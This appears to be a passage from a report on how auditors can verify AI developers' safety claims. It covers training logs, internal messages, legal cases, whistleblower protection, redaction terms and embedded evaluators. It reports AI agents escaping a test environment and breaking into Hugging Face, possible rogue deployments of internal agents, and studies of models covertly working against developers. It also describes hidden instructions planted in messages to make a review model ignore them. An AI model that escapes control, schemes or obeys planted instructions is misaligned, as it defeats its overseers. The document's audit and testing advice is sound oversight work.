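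A signed score also doesn't show that the test was adequate. A test of the biological-weapons filter that used only fifty easy requests would still produce a valid certificate. Testing the finished model can't show how the developer trained it, so it can't confirm the chain-of-thought claim.

For an auditor to check a developer's account of a training run, the developer would have to record hashes of its code, data and saved copies of the model during training. The auditor could then pick a random stretch of the run, repeat it from one saved copy to the next, and compare the resulting weights. The weights would match only approximately because of small differences between computers, and repeating even 1% of a very large run might cost a great deal. The auditor would also have to read the reward code, because Anthropic's faulty environments would have produced valid hashes and repeating the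 training would have reproduced the same mistake.

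## Comparing formal documents with internal communications

Logs and computing bills show what a developer's systems did, but rarely what its managers knew when they signed a statement about those systems. Auditors need internal emails, chat messages and slides to find that out. Some are as clear as the TÜV SÜD engineer's email about the Brumadinho dam, but most are harder to interpret. Two of the best-known cases built on internal messages, against the software company SolarWinds and a Boeing pilot, ended without any court finding that the accused had lied.

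### How fraud comes to light

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal auditors 15% and managers' reviews 13%. External auditors found no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24% of the frauds, roughly eight times the external auditors' share.

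The comparison is a little unfair to external auditors. They look mainly for false accounts, which featured in only 6% of the cases, while 90% involved employees stealing or misusing an employer's assets. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds. Even so, it gives auditors good reason to talk to staff as well as read documents, especially since the culprits tried to conceal the fraud in all but 11% of cases and forged paper documents in 39%.

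ACFE also found that organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud typically caught it after 11 months, compared with 17 months at organisations without one. The difference may be only because better-run organisations are more likely to have hotlines. Nobody has similar figures for false AI safety claims.

### The review, step by step

Suppose the invented chatbot developer published a risk report on 1 March that reads, "The filter checks every request and blocks 99% of dangerous ones." An auditor who wants to know whether staff believed this could work in the following order:

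1. List the formal statements with their dates. The auditor copies the exact words and notes who signed them, when, and what period they cover. Summaries need their own entries, because they can promise more than the document they summarise, as OpenAI's summary of its Department of War agreement did.
2. Secure the messages. Before naming the claims under review, the auditor asks the developer in writing to suspend automatic deletion in email, chat, shared documents and any phones that staff use for work. The IT department should confirm when it did this and what the system had already deleted.
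3. Choose whose messages to read. The auditor starts with the person who signed the report and works back to whoever supplied the facts. The engineer who ran the tests is usually a better source than the chief executive, and so is anyone who objected or resigned shortly before the signing.
4. Search by event as well as by keyword. A search for "filter" won't find "Are we really shipping this?" The auditor should therefore also read everything the chosen people wrote in the few days around each test, signature and launch.
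5. Put messages, test results, approvals and edits on one timeline, in one time zone. A worried message means one thing if it came before the engineers fixed the fault and another if it came afterwards.
6. Interview staff without their managers. "What did you mean by this?" is a better opening than "Why did you hide this?" The auditor should also ask the person who received the message, and shouldn't promise anonymity if only three people could have known the answer.
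7. Put each apparent gap to the company in writing. The auditor sets the formal sentence beside the message and asks for a record that would explain the difference. The company's reply goes in the file, whether or not it is convincing.

The auditor usually can't force the developer to hand over messages. If the developer refuses, the auditor can still interview people and compare public documents, but has to record which messages the developer withheld.

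### Four kinds of gap

An internal message can seem to contradict a formal statement for different reasons. These invented messages all concern the sentence in the 1 March report.

| Kind of gap | Internal message | What would confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False statement | 26 February: "Final run came in at 91%. We'll keep January's number." | The log of the final run |
| True statement that went stale | 20 March: "The new model is live and the filter only catches 80% on it." | The launch date, and whether the developer still publishes 99% |
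| Undisclosed exception | 5 March: "Remember that the toxicology accounts skip the filter." | The settings for those accounts on 1 March |
| Loose talk | 27 February: "This filter is a dumpster fire." | Nothing yet; the author might mean its code, its speed or its false alarms |

If a statement is false, the developer has to correct it, and the auditor has to find out who knew it was false and reconsider what else those people have said. If the statement has become outdated, people may not have lied, but the developer should withdraw it or add a date. If it leaves out an exception, adding the exception may be enough.

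A loose remark in an internal message can be a useful lead, but it isn't a finding. An employee who calls a filter "a dumpster fire", for example, probably has a reason. To tell a loose remark from a contradiction, the auditor can try to rewrite the message as a claim about a particular system on a particular date. If that requires guessing, the message doesn't yet contradict the formal document.

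### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells network management software to companies and governments. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, an attack that the US government later attributed to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that a security statement on the company's website had misled investors. The SEC relied heavily on what staff had written internally.

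| Subject | Public security statement | Internal text or fact cited by the SEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Staff get access on a need-to-know, least-privilege basis | A 2019 presentation called access to critical systems and data "inappropriate" |
| Passwords | The company enforces complex passwords | The password for one server was "solarwinds123" |
| Software development | The company follows a secure development process | A January 2018 email said that improvement was needed and that teams would begin adopting the process that year |
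| Security in general | No matching claim | A November 2020 message said, "We're so far from being a security minded company" |

The password is the easiest item to assess because it plainly broke the published rule, but a single weak password could still be an exception in a company that usually followed its policy. The 2018 email suggests that SolarWinds had described a plan as if it were current practice, so the statement may have been false when published and become more accurate later. The November 2020 message, though vivid, doesn't identify a missing control.

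In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer granted most of SolarWinds' request to dismiss the case, but he let the SEC pursue its fraud claims over the security statement because of its allegations about access and passwords. He dismissed the claims based on the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts, which he considered too general for investors to rely on. He also dismissed the claims about what SolarWinds disclosed after the attack.

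At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling established only that the SEC had described a possible fraud. SolarWinds later argued that it had the controls it described and that the SEC had taken remarks about particular shortcomings out of context. The judge never decided who was right. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case for good, saying that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

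The dismissal doesn't show that the security statement was true, but it does mean that anyone who cites the messages as proof of fraud is citing one side's reading of them. Security staff often write bleak presentations because part of their job is to find weaknesses and ask for money to fix them. An auditor who found the 2019 slide could ask its author which systems it referred to, then get the list of accounts for that month and count how many had more access than their owners needed. The public statement was roughly right if the count was 12 out of 3,000, and false if it was 1,500, whatever anybody meant by "inappropriate".

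### The Boeing pilot

Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX, dealt with the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need. That included whether pilots needed to know about MCAS, the software later involved in both crashes. The timeline matters more in his case than any one message.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March 2016 | Forkner asks the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, because it operates only far outside normal flight |
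| 15 November 2016 | After a simulator session, he tells a colleague that MCAS now works at much lower speeds and is "running rampant" |
| Same conversation | He writes, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)"; the colleague replies that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told them |
| January 2017 | He asks the FAA to delete MCAS from its draft report, again because it operates far outside normal flight |
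| July 2017 | The FAA publishes the report without MCAS |

Forkner wrote, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", though many people remember the quote without its last word. He was saying that he had given the FAA information he now thought was wrong, but hadn't known that at the time. If he was right, his March 2016 statement had become outdated as Boeing's engineers changed the software.

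Forkner's conduct in January 2017 is harder to explain. Prosecutors argued that he knew by then that MCAS worked at lower speeds and kept this from the FAA to spare Boeing's customers the cost of extra training. His lawyers argued that he had been describing a faulty simulator, that Boeing's engineers had never properly told him about the change, and that the company was scapegoating him. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

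The year before, Boeing had accepted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about MCAS, and had agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A company can have good commercial reasons to accept such a statement, and neither pilot was a party to the agreement. An acquittal means only that prosecutors didn't prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, so it doesn't establish that the FAA had accurate information.

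An auditor has an easier question to answer than the jury did. The jury had to decide whether Forkner lied, which depends on his state of mind. Whether or not he lied, the FAA group had an incomplete description of MCAS, and an auditor could have shown that from the engineering records. The simulator's fault reports might also have settled whether he was describing the aircraft or a simulator bug. In the audit report, it is best to write "the statement was wrong from this date" and add "he knew" only if separate evidence supports it.

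Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, but its regulator, the FAA, received them only in October, after both crashes and while it was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. An auditor should therefore ask a developer whether it has already given relevant messages to anyone else.

### Meta on trial

In early 2026, juries in two states saw years of internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico's attorney general accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its services were for children. In Los Angeles, a young woman claimed that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her through features designed to be addictive.

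| Where the comparison arose | Public text | Internal text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles trial | Instagram doesn't allow children under 13 | An internal estimate of about 4 million users under 13 in 2015 |
| New Mexico trial | In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg promised encrypted messaging, along with work to detect abuse | That month, Meta's head of content policy called the plan "so irresponsible" |
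| Separate federal case brought by 33 states | In late 2021, bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of Instagram views | In a 2021 survey, 28% of Instagram users had seen bullying in the past week |

The age rule and the estimate of 4 million can both be accurate, since a company may forbid something and fail to prevent it. But a parent who read only the rule would probably conclude that few young children used Instagram. An auditor should apply the same scrutiny to an AI developer's statement such as "we do not allow use of our model for weapons" by asking how often people try and how often they succeed.

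The remark about encryption is clear evidence that a senior executive objected before the announcement. Meta responded that it had developed more safety features because of such concerns before making encryption the default on Messenger in 2023. If it did, the remark was a fair warning in 2019 but is weaker evidence about the product Meta launched four years later. The auditor would need to compare the executive's objections with the features Meta added.

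The two bullying figures look irreconcilable, but they measure different things. Suppose a user sees 600 items in a week, and each has a 0.055% chance of being bullying:

*chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.00055)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.28*

So both figures could be right. The real data won't fit this neatly, because some users see far more bullying than others and many people define it more broadly than Meta's rules do. Meta's public figure describes content, while most parents want to know how likely their child is to see bullying. By publishing only the small number, Meta left out information that readers needed. An AI developer could do the same by reporting that 0.01% of conversations get past its filter without saying that, at 100 million conversations a day, this amounts to 10,000 conversations daily.

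The Los Angeles jury also heard about a chat in which Meta employees compared Instagram to a drug and themselves to "pushers". On its own, this is casual talk, and Meta complained that its opponents had quoted selectively. The state of Meta's research on compulsive use is much better evidence of what the company knew.

On 24 March 2026 the New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the woman a total of $6 million. Meta said it would appeal against both verdicts. Only the New Mexico verdict bears directly on whether Meta's public statements were misleading, because the Los Angeles jury decided whether the companies had been careless in designing their products and warning users.

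### Did the model need a safety review?

In October 2023 Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would go to the board for review before release. OpenAI announced its GPT-4 Turbo model the next month.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which also made Microsoft's 2019 contract public, produced sworn evidence about how this arrangement worked. On 6 May 2026, the court played video testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "no".

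Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu sobre padrões de segurança de IA* (2026) reports that she also described checking Altman's account with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and finding that the two versions didn't match. An auditor would want her to have done this, because Kwon was the person whose approval Altman had cited.

| Source | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
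| Microsoft's public description, October 2023 | Models that reach an agreed capability threshold go to the board before release |
| Altman's statement to Murati, as she recalled it | The legal team had decided that this model didn't have to |
| Kwon's answer to Murati, as she recalled it | Not the same as Altman's account |

Murati testified under penalty of perjury, so her account deserves more weight than a passing remark in a chat. But she was recalling events from years earlier, and she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. Altman could also have misunderstood what a lawyer told him and been wrong without lying. Murati's belief that he wasn't telling the truth is at least as much evidence of her opinion of him as of what he knew.

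Her testimony also doesn't show that the public description was false. If the model was below the agreed threshold, it needed no review, even if nobody in the legal team had said so. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo put this to an expert on nonprofit boards, who said that a board couldn't accept such conduct. The expert was assuming that Molo would prove his claims, so his answer isn't evidence that they are true.

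Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also used testimony from Murati and two former board members, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, to attack Altman's credibility while cross-examining him. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and that Musk said he would appeal. Musk had sued over OpenAI's alleged betrayal of its nonprofit mission. An auditor could determine whether a particular model should have gone to the safety board from the agreed thresholds, the model's test results and the board's list of reviews, but not from a verdict on Musk's claim.

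### OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees can be excellent sources because they know the company and no longer depend on it for a salary. But in May 2024 Vox reported that many former OpenAI employees had still depended on the company to keep their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel that equity unless the departing employee signed a release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

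Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million. Altman then wrote publicly that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox found his signature on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity.

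Altman's public statement is consistent with his signature if he signed without reading closely, as busy executives often do. The signature shows that he formally approved the power, but not that he knew about it. The power was an exception to the ordinary meaning of "vested", and some employees apparently learned of it only as they left. An auditor who receives a safety attestation signed by a chief executive should ask what the executive read before signing.

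After the press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their equity and released most of them from the promise. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns.

If former employees stand to lose a large sum under these agreements by speaking, those with serious concerns may be as quiet as those with none, so the absence of complaints is little evidence that all was well. The auditor should ask for every version of the exit agreement used during the audit period and for the number of people who signed it. The developer can also release former staff in writing to speak to the auditor. If it won't, the audit report should mention that.

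### What whistleblower law adds

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that somebody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws didn't help the signatories of the 2024 letter, because the dangers they feared weren't illegal. California's SB 53 also covers reports of serious danger when the developer hasn't broken any law.

But it protects only employees responsible for managing such risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. This part of the act might not cover an ordinary engineer who noticed that somebody had switched off the biological-weapons filter, or a contractor hired to test the filter. Other employment laws might protect them, but an auditor shouldn't assure them of that.

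SB 53 also creates a record that auditors can request. Large developers must have an anonymous channel through which protected employees can report dangers. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly. An auditor could compare those quarterly records with the published risk report. If staff had reported three faults in the filter by February and the March risk report omits all three, the developer should explain why.

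The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect more people. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

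Legal protection helps only if an employee can show why the employer acted. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Some staff will also hesitate to speak up because OpenAI dismissed three employees in October (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). An auditor can reduce the risk to staff by interviewing 20 people, including some who probably know nothing, so that managers can't easily tell who raised a problem.

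### Privilege and deleted messages

Auditors won't be able to see some relevant messages because of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A developer has an honest reason to withhold these messages. In the United States, a company that shows privileged advice to an outside auditor will often lose the protection, and people who sue the company may then be able to demand it.

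Privilege covers legal advice, not the underlying facts. A test result doesn't become privileged because an engineer emailed it to a lawyer, and copying a lawyer into a discussion doesn't make the whole discussion legal advice. The auditor can ask for a list of withheld messages with each one's date, author, recipients and general subject. If the developer withholds an email about whether a model needed review, the auditor can ask for the review board's minutes instead.

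Messages may also have been deleted. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats for an antitrust case brought by Epic Games and others. Google had let employees decide which chats to keep and automatically deleted the rest after 24 hours. At the trial later that year, Donato told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

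An auditor should be slower to draw that conclusion when no one had a duty to keep the messages. Many companies delete chats after 90 days to save money or protect privacy. If the developer adopted its deletion rule two years ago and applies it to everyone, the missing messages are weak evidence about the filter. But if the safety team switched to disappearing messages the week the auditor arrived, the auditor should ask who suggested it and look for copies on the recipients' devices.

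### Too many messages, and the errors of software that reads them

If an auditor reviews the messages of 40 people who each write 60 a day, 120 working days produce 288,000 messages. Someone who reads 200 an hour would need 1,440 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Many reviewers therefore first use a language model to select the messages that look relevant.

Imagine that 400 of the messages matter. The model finds 90% of those, and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

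- It correctly flags 0.90 × 400 = 360 messages.
- It wrongly flags 0.02 × 287,600 = 5,752.
- A person then has to read 6,112 messages, which takes about 31 hours, and 94% of them turn out to be irrelevant.
- The model misses 40 relevant messages, which stay among the 281,888 that nobody reads.

Checking a random sample of the unread messages is a weak safeguard when relevant ones are this rare. A sample of 3,000 would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none of the missing 40. The auditor can learn more from the event search. If people reading everything written around the launch found 50 relevant messages and the model had flagged only 35 of them, the model is probably missing far more than 10% of relevant messages.

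The model's mistakes won't be random either. It may take a joke literally, or miss a serious warning because staff refer to the filter by a nickname. It might also omit a crucial word, for example by summarizing Forkner's message as "Pilot admits lying to regulators", which leaves out "unknowingly". A person should therefore read every original message the auditor intends to cite, and the conversation around it.

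An auditor searching an AI developer's messages for evidence against the company shouldn't rely solely on the company's own model. The developer's staff also know that a model may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads, so a message could contain a line telling the model to mark the conversation as irrelevant. To test whether the model would follow such a line, the auditor can add one to copies of a few messages already known to matter and see whether the model still flags them.

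## Access, payment and the right to publish

An auditor can compare a safety claim with logs and messages only if the developer provides them, and can tell the public about a problem only if the contract allows it. The two sides should agree on access and publication terms before the work starts, because the developer has much less reason to grant them once the auditor has found a problem.

### Five terms to settle first

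Before an auditor examines the hypothetical chatbot developer's filter, the contract should settle five questions. Each answer limits what the auditor can prove in the finished report.

1. What may the auditor see, and for how long? If the contract covers test logs but not computing bills, the auditor can't find out whether the developer left any tests out. Time matters too, since an auditor with every log and two days to read them won't get far.
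2. Who chooses the scope? The developer might offer its English filter, which it knows to be good, and leave out the French one. It might also limit the auditor to rerunning its own tests, which will produce 99% again even if they were too easy.
3. Who pays, and when? If most of the fee falls due after the developer has read the draft, the developer can use it to bargain over the wording.
4. Who may remove text? A redaction right is a developer's contractual right to remove information from an outsider's report before publication. If it covers anything "non-public", it covers the filter's failure rate.
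5. Can either side leave silently? If the auditor resigns over missing records and can't say so, customers will never learn that there was an audit.

The industry's starting position on scope favours the developer. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's work, testing the model by their own methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. It lets the developer decide when to bring assessors in and how deep they go. This is sensible for a company that wants help with its own tests, but an auditor whose readers are outside the company needs more say in those decisions.

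### Blocking a conclusion, or removing the evidence

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. They had informally agreed with METR to check for confidential material and not to interfere with its conclusions about risk. METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

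The informal understanding held, but METR didn't reach a conclusion that OpenAI badly wanted to suppress. If the incidents OpenAI shared privately had alarmed METR instead of partly reassuring it, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing its conclusion.

A veto like this does little to weaken a favourable report if there is only one evaluator. Suppose the evaluator clears 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. The developer would publish a clearance with or without a veto, so either way a published clearance is 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. The veto matters when the result is bad, because readers then see nothing, as with New York's unpublished hiring audits.

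A developer's control over publication does more damage if it hires three evaluators and publishes only the favourable reports. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe model and their mistakes are independent, an unsafe model has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of getting at least one clearance, while a safe model is almost certain to get one. A reader who knows only that at least one evaluator cleared the model should therefore use a likelihood ratio of about 2. An auditor should ask how many other evaluators have examined the same question and what happened to their reports.

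Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR was also free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence for those conclusions, METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

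That table is useful, but it can't replace the evidence. The redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. As thezvi notes, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. Readers can learn that METR considered no bottleneck likely to do this, but they can't check its reasoning.

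### One report for the developer and another for the public

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tried a closer arrangement inside OpenAI. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and issued their devices, which never left the premises. The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring of OpenAI's own agents.

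OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed. A reader of the summary therefore knows less about the gaps than a reader of the Anthropic assessment, even though the evaluators had seen the code.

OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They had found the weaknesses themselves but hadn't verified the fixes, so the only source for that claim is OpenAI. The review also covered only the system in place on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. An auditor who wants to confirm repairs should put a return visit in the contract, with a date and the same access as before.

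### Leaving without a trace

METR had more editorial freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents working inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly resistant to security measures.

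None of the four companies had the right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR noted these changes only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

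Any participant could also have left silently before approving the use of its information. Suppose ten companies join such a project, three have alarming results, and two of those three leave. Readers would see one alarming case among eight companies, or 12.5%, when the true share is 30%. The report names four participants, and under its terms readers cannot find out whether a fifth had started.

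METR is unusually frank about how its dependence on good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore good evidence about the four companies as a group, but a customer of one of them can't use it to judge its own supplier.

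The table compares the engagements METR completed.

| Engagement in 2026 | What the evaluators saw | The developer's power over publication | What readers could learn about removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies, February to March | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public answers | No approval of the report; redaction and silent exit allowed | METR noted removals it judged highly relevant |
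| Review of Anthropic's February section on automated research | Survey questions and other unpublished material | Veto | Anthropic allowed publication without redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's written answers | Approval of the text; legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information | METR disclosed the right and reported no changed conclusions |
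| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI with Redwood Research, July to August | Internal code, documentation and some staff | Public summary only, open to redaction | The evaluators couldn't disclose redactions |
| Acceleration assessment at Anthropic, August to October | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | METR disclosed that most of the most informative evidence was missing |

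More access did not bring more freedom to publish. The Frontier Risk Report gave the companies the least control over the text. In the OpenAI pilot, evaluators had access to the code, but the public received only a summary.

### The developers' case for confidentiality

Some findings should stay private. If an auditor discovers a phrase that gets a request past a model's biological-weapons filter, publishing it would help the people the filter exists to stop. Reuters reports that AI companies also fear evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details.

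In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions. He argues that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster. That would worsen the risk METR was measuring. He calls this a trade-off and says the company is still weighing it.

The argument is a good one for hiding methods, but it is harder to apply to a number such as the best estimate of the overall speed-up, from which a rival would learn little about how to achieve it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in what readers learned, since according to KSL it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains any particular deletion.

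An auditor could reasonably accept a clause that lets the developer remove technical details but never a conclusion, and that requires the developer to give a reason for each removal and let the auditor describe the removal and its effect. Somebody outside the company should also compare the redacted and unredacted versions. METR did some of this in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It had the unredacted version and commented on the redactions. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was narrower. Anthropic had not asked for comment on specific redactions, and the review did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence on which the section relied.

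Letting a developer delay publication of a finding is often better than letting it delete the finding. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days. The contract needs a deadline like this, because a developer that can hold back a finding until it has fixed the problem could hold it back indefinitely.

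### The promise of embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work in a developer's offices, usually for weeks or months. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring them in and give them access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first announced arrangement was with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff are to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic pays for this work directly. It was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to try parts of the embedded-evaluator idea with their own money. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

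OpenAI's investigation of a July security failure had already shown how much time matters. The company's AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and eventually got six. At 200 messages an hour, three people working eight-hour days could read about 28,800 messages in that time. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had significantly worse judgement than people.

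### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, before it had announced any contracts for embedded evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding evaluators and was finalising contracts.

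The accounts overlap, because an employee who sends an evaluator a file without permission has communicated with an evaluator and may also have broken a rule. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need the policy in force at the time, the terms of the evaluator's access, the files or messages in question, and evidence of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. Without these, an auditor shouldn't write that OpenAI punished people for candour or that the researchers mishandled secrets.

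The dispute affects other staff regardless of who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His report is second-hand and he has a side in the dispute, but the fear would be understandable after three dismissals. An auditor who starts work at any developer should ask the developer to tell all staff in writing what they may share, with whom, and that it won't penalise them for sharing it. If the developer refuses, the auditor should give less weight to interviews with its staff.

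### The November contracts

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their work mostly concerns alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

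| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, not yet agreed |
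| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; nothing public about internal-only models |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Any auditor should adopt this last term, because a list of refusals shows readers what evidence the auditor lacked.

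OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, but a developer could also use them to keep out a known critic. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which is separate from the company's managers, will also receive the unredacted findings, but readers outside OpenAI can't ask it for a copy.

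The most serious limit is the ban on Transluce publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models. METR's finding at Anthropic depended on scores for three unreleased models, so a similar ban there would have barred METR from publishing its main evidence. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but badly on an unreleased one, it can publish only the favorable result. Transluce can disclose the restriction, and readers should look for that disclosure before they read the results.

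Apollo, which also evaluates models for safety risks, can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these terms. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a grader read the model's reasoning in March. Apollo can publish this if it finds the log or OpenAI signs a statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines to sign, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company learn, before publication, what its staff have said, which may discourage them from talking to Apollo.

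Apollo's other terms are better. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect readers' ability to assess the conclusions.

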